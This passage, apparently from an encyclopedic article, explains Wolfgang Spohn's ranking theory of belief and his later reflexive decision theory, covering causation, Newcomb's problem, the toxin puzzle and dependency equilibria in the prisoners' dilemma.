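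Spohn concluded that the person must also decide how firmly to accept the information, and that the size of the gaps between possibilities matters as well as the order of the possibilities. He used numbers to represent both the firmness and the gaps. If the woman now learns with firmness 2 that the bird is not a penguin, the rule restores exactly the ranks in the first table. When two pieces of information do not conflict, the order in which she learns them normally makes no difference.

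The same method helps Sophia. With the ranks Huber chose for her, she believes with firmness 13 that the forecast predicted rain and with firmness 6 that forecasts are always right. When Tuesday turns out sunny, she stops believing that forecasts are always right and again expects sun on Wednesday.

In *Ranks AGM Style*, Spohn wrote that "belief revision theory does not deserve its name" until its supporters solved this problem. Others have tried to solve it with weaker theories. Adnan Darwiche and Pearl added four rules for repeated changes in 1997. Ranking theory obeys all four, but so do many methods that conflict with one another. Hans Rott, whose doctorate Spohn had supervised, studied a method in which the person learns that one claim is at least as credible as another. Sophia might learn, for instance, that Tuesday's sunshine is at least as credible as the reliability of forecasts.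 This method avoids numbers, but it doesn't determine whether she should raise the credibility of the first claim or lower that of the second. In *A Brief Comparison of Pollock's Defeasible Reasoning and Ranking Functions* (2002), Spohn wrote that it would be presumptuous to call his solution the only one, though he suspected that no weaker theory would do.

### Belief and probability

Probability theory can handle degrees of belief and, in most cases, repeated changes in belief, but it has difficulty with plain belief. Suppose that believing something means giving it a probability above 0.99, and that exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so a person should believe that each one will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which the person knows is false. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox.

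In ranking theory, anyone who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B". If not-A and not-B each have a rank above 0, then "not-A or not-B" does too, since its rank is the smaller of the two. But someone who is sure that some ticket in a lottery will win, and who sees no difference between the tickets, must then give rank 0 to each ticket's winning, and so cannot believe of any ticket that it will lose. Most people who buy a ticket would say they do believe it will lose.

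The two theories are otherwise closely parallel. Replacing addition with taking the smaller number, and multiplication with addition, usually turns a law about probabilities into the matching law about ranks. Spohn could therefore carry over to ranks most of what he knew about probabilistic independence, including the theory of Bayesian networks. In 1988 he compared probability to a fight over territory, in which a team is as strong as all its members together, and ranks to a race, in which a team does as well as its best member.

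Spohn does not think either theory can replace the other. In his view, people sometimes take things to be true and sometimes take them to be probable, and nothing connects these two ways of describing people. He admits that this view makes people out to be "schizophrenic" and sounds rather crazy, but says nobody has yet shown a convincing way to avoid it.

### Measuring ranks

An old objection to ranking theory was that its numbers are arbitrary. A bet can show whether someone gives rain a probability of 0.3 or 0.6, but it is hard to see what would show that a disbelief has rank 4 rather than 5. Spohn concedes that nobody can find this out by introspection.

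Spohn and the philosopher Matthias Hild answered this in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (2008). Contraction means giving up a belief without adopting its opposite. They proved that if a person's repeated contractions follow certain laws, those contractions determine the person's ranks up to a constant factor. *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (2007) is a shorter version of the argument.

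The first bird table shows how this can work. Suppose the woman gives up her belief that the bird is not a penguin, without coming to believe that it is one. The penguin ranks fall by 2. The flying and non-flying non-penguins then have ranks 0 and 1, and the flying and non-flying penguins have ranks 2 and 0. Next she gives up her belief that the bird is neither a non-flying non-penguin nor a flying penguin. She now thinks it could be a non-flying non-penguin but still rules out a flying penguin. From this, an observer can infer that the gap between her two penguin ranks was larger than the gap between her two non-penguin ranks. With enough comparisons of this kind, the observer can recover all her ranks.

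Doubling every rank would change nothing in her behaviour, just as measuring in feet instead of metres does not change a length. So there is no obvious way to tell whether one person's rank of 4 equals another's. Spohn likens this to the economists' problem of comparing how much different people want things, and says he has not yet explored its consequences. The method also assumes that people give up beliefs in the orderly way the laws require. It shows that ranks have a definite meaning for an ideally rational person, but it is less clear that real people have them.

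### Reasons and laws

More than half of *The Laws of Belief* deals with applications, and most of them depend on the concept of a reason. For this Spohn combines the ranks of a proposition and its negation into one number,

τ(B) = κ(not-B) − κ(B),

which is positive if the person believes B and negative if the person disbelieves it. A is a reason for B if τ(B | A) is greater than τ(B | not-A), in other words if A makes B more credible. In the first bird table, τ of "it does not fly" is 2 given that the bird is a penguin and −1 given that it is not. Being a penguin is therefore a reason to think that it does not fly.

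He also used ranks to explain what distinguishes a law of nature from a generalisation that just happens to be true. A passenger who believes that everyone on the bus has a ticket will become less sure about the rest if she meets someone without one. But a person who treats a generalisation as a law still expects the next case to fit after an exception. For Spohn, a law is this kind of attitude, and counterexamples do not refute it. He calls this a total clash with Karl Popper, who held that scientific laws must be open to refutation.

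Many laws hold only under normal conditions. Birds normally fly, and penguins are an exception. A penguin that flies would be an exception to the exception, and ranks can represent each further level with a higher number. Spohn believes he was the first to explain this layering.

### Causes

Spohn's theory of causation takes up more than a hundred pages of the book. He defines A as a direct cause of B if both happened, A came first, and A is a reason for B given everything else that happened before B. This is his definition of direct dependence from the Munich years, with ranks in place of probabilities. Chains of direct causes link indirect causes to their effects.

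Each part of the definition is needed. A wet street is a reason to believe that it rained, but the wetness came after the rain and so did not cause it. A falling barometer comes before a storm and is a reason to expect one, but once the low air pressure is given, the barometer does not make the storm any more credible.

In *Deterministic Causation*, Spohn claims that his theory is better than every theory based on regularities or on counterfactuals. One case that favours him involves two marksmen who hit a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. The victim would have died without the first shot, so on a simple counterfactual test that shot was not a cause of the death. The same is true of the second shot, so on this test neither shot caused the death. With ranks, someone who knows about the second shot may believe with firmness 1 that the victim died, and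 learning about the first shot may raise this to 2. Each shot is then a reason to believe that the victim died, given the other shot, so both are causes.

Reasons depend on what a person believes, so if two people have different ranking functions, A may be a cause of B relative to one function but not the other. This is a difficulty because most people think smoking caused lung cancer long before anyone believed it did. Spohn describes this part of his theory as subjective to a crazy degree.

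The philosopher James Woodward's widely used account avoids the problem by tying causation to intervention. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if changing X from outside would change Y in suitable circumstances. Whether Y would change does not depend on what anyone believes, which fits how scientists use experiments. A supporter of this view can object that Spohn has explained when people judge something to be a cause, not what causes are.

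Spohn's answer is a theory of objectification, which sets out how far features of someone's ranking function can be true or false. He follows David Hume, who held that people project their own habits of expectation onto the world. Suppose someone expects a lamp to light when, and only when, a switch is pressed. That expectation corresponds to a regularity that either holds or does not, so it can be true or false. But no such regularity corresponds to whether the person holds the expectation with firmness 3 or 7. According to Spohn, causal judgements can largely be objectified under certain conditions, which other philosophers often mistake for part of the definition of a cause.

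This makes the problem much less serious, but the qualifications matter in the case of the marksmen, where the theory does best against counterfactual theories. The first shot counts as a cause only because it raises a firmness of belief from 1 to 2. The theory's claim to objectivity is weakest here, because firmness is the feature of a ranking function that is hardest to match with anything in the world.

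Huber, who says Spohn taught him ranking theory, took a different approach. He introduced ranks that measure how remote a possibility actually is, whatever anyone believes. He defined counterfactuals in terms of these ranks, and then causation in terms of counterfactuals. On his account, causation doesn't depend on a believer, but Huber has to explain how people could find out the ranks. He has proposed using statistics, in particular the most frequent outcome in a series of cases.

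### Ideal believers and their evidence

Ranking theory assumes that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which no real person does. Spohn accepted that this was a problem but set it aside "because I don't have anything to say about the problem". The American philosopher John Pollock instead held that rules of rationality must be rules that people can follow. He described reasoning as a series of steps that a computer could carry out, each of which later information might defeat. Spohn replied that a theory made up only of such steps offers no independent standard for judging whether the steps are good. He meant his own theory to provide that standard.

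Jonathan Weisberg raised a more technical objection, which also applies to probability theory. Suppose a woman sees a sock that looks red and comes to believe it is red. If she later learns that the lamp in the room is red, she should become less sure. But before she looked, she treated the colour of the sock and the colour of the lamp as independent. The updating rule preserves this independence when she changes her belief about the sock, so learning about the lamp still cannot affect that belief.

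Huber defends the theory against this charge. One possible reply is that looking at the sock changes her beliefs about the sock and the lamp together, so she applied the rule to the wrong input. This preserves the rule, but much then depends on choosing the right input, and the theory doesn't explain how to do that. Spohn had said in 1988 that the theory doesn't cover the first effect of an experience on someone's beliefs, only how the remaining beliefs should adjust. In *The Laws of Belief* he went further and tried to connect how things look with how they are. He proposed that people may presume, before any particular experience, that if things look a certain way, that is a reason to believe they are that way, though they may later find grounds to doubt it.

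Huber called the book "an invaluable resource for formal epistemology". In 2014 a German philosophy journal published comments on it by Rott and Ralf Busse, with Spohn's replies.

### Why obey the laws, and who uses them?

Huber also offered a reason for following the theory. In 2007 he proved that people's beliefs are guaranteed to stay consistent and logically complete through any series of experiences if and only if their degrees of disbelief obey the laws of ranking theory and they update them by its rules. He claims only that this is a reason for people who want such beliefs.

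In 2020 the philosopher Eric Raidl and Spohn argued from accuracy instead. Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy had scored people's comparisons of confidence by penalising them whenever they were more confident of something false than of something true. This scoring favoured probabilities and excluded ranks. Raidl and Spohn also rewarded correct comparisons and gave some comparisons priority over others, and under this scoring ranking functions did best. They argued that accuracy alone cannot settle which kind of degrees of belief is rational, because the result depends on how accuracy is scored. They did not argue that their own scoring was better.

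Computer scientists took up the theory early. Spohn presented it at an artificial intelligence conference as *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning* (1988), and recommended it as similar in structure to probability theory but easier to compute. The theory suits programs that reason using rules with exceptions. In ordinary logic, "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "no penguins fly" lead to a contradiction if any penguin exists. With ranks, a program can take "birds normally fly" to mean that a flying bird has a lower rank than a non-flying one, and "penguins normally don't fly" to mean that a non-flying penguin has a lower rank than a flying one. The first bird table satisfies both rules. Pearl's System Z (1990) finds the lowest ranks that satisfy a list of such rules.

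The computer scientist Gabriele Kern-Isberner developed another method, which penalizes each possibility for every rule it breaks. She extended it to learning new rules as well as new facts, and wrote a survey of ranking theory with Spohn and Niels Skovgaard-Olsen for the *Handbook of Rationality*. A software library, Linglib's *Spohn (1988)*, contains the definitions from the 1988 paper and uses different degrees of firmness to distinguish hearsay from direct observation.

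Psychologists have made less use of it. Skovgaard-Olsen, who took his doctorate at Konstanz, and his colleagues tested an idea from Spohn's work on conditionals, that "if A, then B" often expresses that A is a reason for B. In 2016 they found that people judge such sentences partly by whether A is relevant to B. But they asked people about probabilities, which are easier to elicit than ranks, and by 2021 nobody had directly tested whether people's disbeliefs follow Spohn's laws. In Colombia, Miguel Fonseca Martínez proposed in *Belief & Society* (2023) using the theory's accounts of reasons, normal conditions and causes as a set of methods for the social sciences.

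## Why did he change his mind about Newcomb's problem?

Spohn had been a two-boxer about Newcomb's problem since 1976, and he remained one while he was working out ranking theory. But in April 2003, at a conference in Irvine, California, for the philosopher Karel Lambert's 75th birthday, he argued for taking only the closed box. The talk was a first version of *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, which came out in 2012. He had already announced the change in print in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003), which he had begun writing in the summer of 2000.

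An old taunt against two-boxers bothered Spohn: if they are so smart, why aren't they rich? Two-boxers usually end up with far less money than one-boxers. David Lewis replied that rational people can't help this if someone rewards irrationality in advance. Spohn had long accepted this reply, but in 2003 he called it "feeble-minded", and by 2012 it sounded "self-pitying" to him. He came to think that rational people should be able to adapt to whatever brings success.

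Two-boxing looked even worse to Spohn when the problem was repeated. Suppose a woman faces the boxes once a day for a hundred days. On the last day she will take both, and a good predictor will expect that. Nothing she does on the ninety-ninth day can change that prediction, so she takes both then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Spohn found it absurd that she ends up with $100,000 when a one-boxer could have had about $100 million.

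Lewis could accept every figure and still say that the woman did the best she could with the boxes she found, so none of this refutes him. Spohn needed a theory on which taking one box is rational, and he wanted it to keep causal decision theory.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that Spohn thought made his point more clearly than Newcomb's problem. A scientist offers a man $10,000 if, by midnight, he firmly intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him miserable for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The money depends only on a brain scan that will establish whether he has the intention. The man would gladly be sick for $10,000. But he knows that by noon the scan will be over and he will have no reason to drink, so it seems that he cannot form the intention.

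Diagrams in decision theory normally show the act and the events around it, but not the decision. Spohn added the decision as a separate variable, meaning the whole set of beliefs and desires that leads to the act. If the man decides before midnight to drink, his decision causes both the scanner to register his intention and him to drink the next day. He gets $10,000 and a few bad hours if he decides to drink, and nothing if he decides not to. So he should decide to drink, and at noon he empties the glass "without wasting any further thought".

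Spohn calls this reflexive decision theory because people reflect on their own decision situations as causes of what they do. The American philosopher Ellery Eells had taken the first step toward it in 1982.

The man could reconsider at noon. Spohn agrees, but holds that anyone who expects to reconsider, or even leaves the possibility open, has not yet decided, and the scanner would show this. His view owes much to Edward McClennen's idea of resolute choice, in which people make a plan and stick to it. Under the more widely accepted rule of sophisticated choice, people predict what they will want later and plan around it. In Spohn's theory the two rules differ only in when people decide. People can often choose when to decide, and the man does better by deciding early.

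This explains why he would want to be the kind of person who drinks, but it is less clear that drinking is still rational at noon. In a dialogue near the end of the 2003 paper, Spohn concedes that someone who refuses the glass also maximises expected utility. He says the drinker and the refuser apply the same theory and differ only in how they structure the situation.

### The decision as a common cause

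Spohn treated Newcomb's problem in the same way. Three diagrams are in play:

- **The ordinary diagram:** the choice and the prediction each influence the money, and neither influences the other.
- **Eells's diagram:** an unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the choice.
- **Spohn's diagram:** the decision itself causes both the prediction and the choice.

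The ordinary causal diagram supports two-boxing but doesn't explain the predictor's success. By Hans Reichenbach's principle, if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Eells therefore added an unknown factor as the common cause of the act and the prediction. But someone who already knows what she has decided learns nothing more about the prediction from her own act, so on Eells's diagram she should still take both boxes. Spohn's "shamefully simple" suggestion was that the decision itself is the common cause.

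Suppose the woman makes up her mind before the prediction, and the predictor is right 95% of the time. The expected amounts are then

deciding on one box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

deciding on both: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000.

An evidential decision theorist would make the same calculation, but here the probabilities describe what the decision causes, which is what a causal decision theorist cares about.

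Spohn used two stories about smoking to show how his view differs from evidential decision theory. In the first, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Giving up cigarettes would then be pointless, and Spohn says that a person with the desire should smoke. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking. Spohn says that a rational person would then not have the desire, and so would not smoke. The first story has the structure of Eells's diagram, and the second has the structure of Spohn's. For Spohn, the fact that an act is bad news counts against it only if the decision behind the act also causes the bad outcome.

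Spohn still had to remove the decision from the diagram, because the usual rule for choosing between acts applies to ordinary diagrams, which leave it out. Removing a common cause from a causal diagram puts an arrow between its two effects. Normally this arrow runs from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the choice. But causal decision theorists of Spohn's kind delete all arrows that lead into an act, so the link would disappear and two-boxing would win again. Spohn therefore stipulated that the arrow should run from the choice to the prediction. He called it a "shadow arrow", which means only that the two have a common cause, not that the choice changes the past. He argued that if a side effect of the decision came *after* the act, its arrow would survive, and that timing alone should make no difference.

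The conclusion depends on this stipulation. A two-boxer can agree that timing makes no difference and conclude the opposite, that the link should be removed in both cases, because the act causes neither side effect. Spohn's claim to be a causal decision theorist therefore fits his treatment of the decision better than his treatment of the act.

### Committed all along?

In the toxin puzzle, the man hears of the offer in time to decide before the scan, but the woman in Newcomb's problem may hear of the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, and discovers this when she thinks about it. He grants that this sounds strange and may be a weak part of his account, but insists that it is "the only weak part". He compares her commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without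 ever having considered it. He supposes that the predictor has often seen her behave rationally and infers that she will do so again.

The comparison does not give Spohn enough support. People can answer the question about polar bears from what they already know about them and Africa, but the woman's general rationality settles her choice in favour of one box only if taking one box is rational, which is the point in dispute. If rational people take both boxes, a predictor who has noticed how rational she is will leave the closed box empty. So Spohn's account and the two-boxer's are both consistent. Also, once the predictor has set up the boxes, she cannot choose to have decided earlier.

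He was more cautious in 2003, when he wrote that a person *may* see the situation his way, but that he could not say she should, because it is too unclear how the predictor works. In his view, she should take one box if she is sure enough that the predictor has understood her. The title of the 2012 paper says outright that causal decision theorists "should one-box".

According to Spohn, people mostly responded to these arguments with incredulity. In his dialogue he gave their objections to a character called "opposing wisdom", whose doubts he said he still felt very strongly. Max Albert and Ronald Heiner, who also defended one-boxing, assumed that people are either greedy or able to resist temptation, and that the predictor can to some extent tell which. If evolution rewards high payoffs, only those who resist temptation survive. Spohn admitted that this makes more immediate sense than his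 own account. But he was looking for a reason for a two-boxer to become a one-boxer, and their account explains only how one-boxers could come to exist.

### Cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma

Spohn also had a larger problem in mind. In the prisoners' dilemma, two players, here Ann and Bob, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the original story they are criminals in separate cells, and to defect is to confess. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's:

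| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Joint defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer joint cooperation. If they know they will play a hundred times, the backward reasoning from the repeated Newcomb problem implies that they should defect in every round. Spohn considered this "an outright refutation of the underlying theory of rationality".

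In a Nash equilibrium the players' choices are probabilistically independent. Spohn dropped this requirement. He had first thought of doing so in 1982, but dismissed the idea as nonsense because it seemed to require each player's act to influence the other's. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, gives a short account of the result. Each of Ann's actions *a* has the conditional expected payoff

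V(*a*) = P(*b*₁ | *a*) · u(*a*, *b*₁) + P(*b*₂ | *a*) · u(*a*, *b*₂) + …

where *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are Bob's possible actions and u is Ann's payoff. A dependency equilibrium is an assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes in which every action that a player might take has at least as high a V as any other action open to that player.

Here is an example for the prisoners' dilemma:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
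|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| **Ann defects** | 1/9 | 2/9 |

If Ann cooperates, the probability that Bob does too is 5/6, so her expected payoff is 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 0 = 5/3. If she defects, the probability that he cooperates is 1/3, so her expected payoff is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/3. Neither action is better, and the same holds for Bob.

This is one of a family of equilibria. For any number *x* between 0 and 1, joint cooperation can have probability ½*x*(1 + *x*), each mixed outcome ½*x*(1 − *x*), and joint defection ½(1 − *x*)(2 − *x*). Each player's expected payoff is then 1 + *x*, which approaches 2 as *x* approaches 1. The example has *x* = 2/3.

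When joint cooperation is certain, the formula for V can't be applied to defection, because probabilities given that Ann defects are undefined. Spohn's definition therefore uses a sequence of distributions that give every outcome a positive probability and converge to the one in question. That distribution is an equilibrium if the condition on V holds in the limit for some such sequence. Certain cooperation is an equilibrium by this definition, because in the family above both actions are worth 1 + *x*, which approaches 2.

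The test is lenient because it requires only that *some* sequence works. If the players' choices stayed independent along the sequence, defecting would be worth 3 in the limit. Cooperating with certainty is an equilibrium only if each player thinks that, if they defected, the other would be at least as likely to defect as to cooperate.

Robert Aumann had already allowed for dependent choices in 1974. In his correlated equilibria, a mediator can draw an outcome at random and tell each player only their own part, and nobody gains by disobeying. These equilibria don't allow cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma, since anyone told to cooperate would gain by defecting. In another game, two players get 6 each if both give way and nothing if both fight. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. The highest equal expected payoff in this game is 4⅔ in a Nash equilibrium, 5¼ in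 a correlated equilibrium and 6 in a dependency equilibrium.

### Too many equilibria, and a missing cause

A game can have many dependency equilibria, and some are bad. In the prisoners' dilemma, joint defection is still one, and another gives Ann 2 and Bob only 1. Matching pennies has one in which the coins always match. The player who needs them to differ then loses whichever side he shows, so he has no reason to prefer either side. Spohn replied that selecting among Nash equilibria is also a problem, and that theories of bargaining should help with both. He added that in the prisoners' dilemma no other dependency equilibrium gives either player more than joint cooperation does.

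He put more effort into answering the objection that Ann and Bob's choices can't depend on each other because they are in separate cells. He again proposed a common cause. In the interview *Reflexive Decision and Game Theory* (2022), he explained that fever and cough go together because an infection causes both. Criminals who have worked together for years may know each other's thinking well enough for their decisions to be linked in a similar way. In 2003 he had gone further and claimed that rationality alone could link two players, even without communication.

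The common cause makes the correlation possible, but it doesn't show why Ann should stay loyal once she is in her cell and could gain by defecting. In the dialogue Spohn calls this "the hardest question of all". A man who fails to commit himself to drinking the toxin harms himself, but Ann harms Bob if she breaks her commitment. Spohn suggests that some joint commitments may be irrational for either player to break, but he then retreats to saying that cooperation is at least one rational option. By 2007 he was writing that the players are free to keep the link or to break it. A defender of the standard view could accept most of this modest conclusion and still think that Ann would do better to break the link.

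### The Koselleck project

In 2019 the DFG awarded a grant for a project on these ideas under its Reinhart Koselleck programme. In his *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, Spohn called the plan "very risky" and, if he was right, "utterly ground-breaking". He wanted to change the ideal of rational choice, whereas economists usually accept the standard theory as the ideal and study how people fall short of it.

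His example was the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide £10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. According to standard theory, the second person should accept even £1. In experiments, people often refuse such offers, and proposers tend to offer £4 or £5. Many economists conclude that people care about fairness as well as money. Spohn claims that even splits and refusals of low offers are both dependency equilibria, so they may be rational without any special concern for fairness.

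The project also covers changes of mind that standard theory handles badly. The University of Konstanz's *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory* divides the subject into three kinds of rationality: anticipating changes in one's own beliefs and desires, taking into account the side effects of one's state of mind, and choosing when to commit oneself.

The idea of side effects goes back to "The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory", which Spohn published with Anna Kusser in 1992. They argued that pleasure and pain come directly from people's beliefs and desires, as well as from what they do and what happens to them, so it is a mistake to work out the value of an act simply from the pleasure it will lead to. Spohn traces the first hints of the reflexive approach back further, to his doctoral thesis.

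Spohn, Mantas Radzvilas and Gerard Rothfus extend the theory from two players to any number in *Dependency Equilibria*, a manuscript with the same main title as the 2007 paper. They show that players reach a dependency equilibrium if they know enough about the game and about one another's rationality and beliefs, much as Spohn had argued for Nash equilibria in 1982. They also describe how players can reach one by adjusting their beliefs step by step. They reject the charge of magical thinking because their players do not believe that they can influence one another's acts. They say that dependency equilibria build on evidential decision theory, as Nash equilibria build on causal decision theory, but add that nobody has to interpret them this way. The link to evidential decision theory fits poorly with Spohn's insistence that he had never abandoned causal decision theory.

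In 2012 he had admitted that he knew of no general rule for people who expect to face several decisions as their beliefs and desires change. His application to the DFG outlined one, in which people judge their own possible points of view. Learning, for example, usually leads to a better point of view, and brainwashing to a worse one. *Reflective choice* (Spohn 2025) presents a new rule for such situations. He also edited *Dynamic Decision Theory* (2025), a collection in the journal *Theory and Decision*, with Rothfus and Radzvilas. His planned book on all this work, *Reflexive Rationality*, does not seem to have appeared yet. By February 2024 the manuscript had more than doubled from the 200 pages he had when he applied.

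### The Spohn variety

Spohn had warned in 2003 that calculating dependency equilibria was "a messy business", because it involves quadratic equations even for two players. The mathematicians Irem Portakal and Bernd Sturmfels, both associates of the project, were interested for that very reason. In the prisoners' dilemma above, write CD for the outcome in which Ann cooperates and Bob defects, and so on. Ann's two actions are equally good when

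P(CC) · P(DD) = P(CC) · P(DC) + 3 · P(CD) · P(DC) + P(CD) · P(DD).

Bob has a matching equation. Mathematicians call the set of solutions to such polynomial equations a variety, and Portakal and Sturmfels (2022) named this one the Spohn variety in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*. For two players with two options each, it is usually an elliptic curve, a type of curve studied closely in number theory. For typical games of any other size, explicit formulas generate its points. A Nash equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability is a point on the variety where the players' actions are probabilistically independent.

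The two mathematicians set aside cases with zero probabilities, including the case where both players are certain to cooperate. In *Elliptic Curves in Game Theory*, Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025) examined these cases in games with two players and two options each. They proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a game is a dependency equilibrium, as Spohn had said. They also proved that every prisoners' dilemma has infinitely many dependency equilibria that are better for both players than joint defection, and that it is always a dependency equilibrium for both players to cooperate with certainty.

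In *Totally Mixed Conditional Independence Equilibria of Generic Games*, Bouyer, Portakal and Sendra-Arranz (2025) study games in which only some players' choices depend on each other. They record these dependencies in a graph whose points are the players, using the same notion of conditional independence that Spohn had worked on in Munich. Nash equilibria, where nobody's choice depends on anyone else's, are one extreme, and dependency equilibria are the other. They extend earlier results from games with two options per player to games of any size. In one example, three players have four, two and two options. No Nash equilibrium of this game gives every action a positive probability, but some equilibria do once the two players with two options each coordinate.
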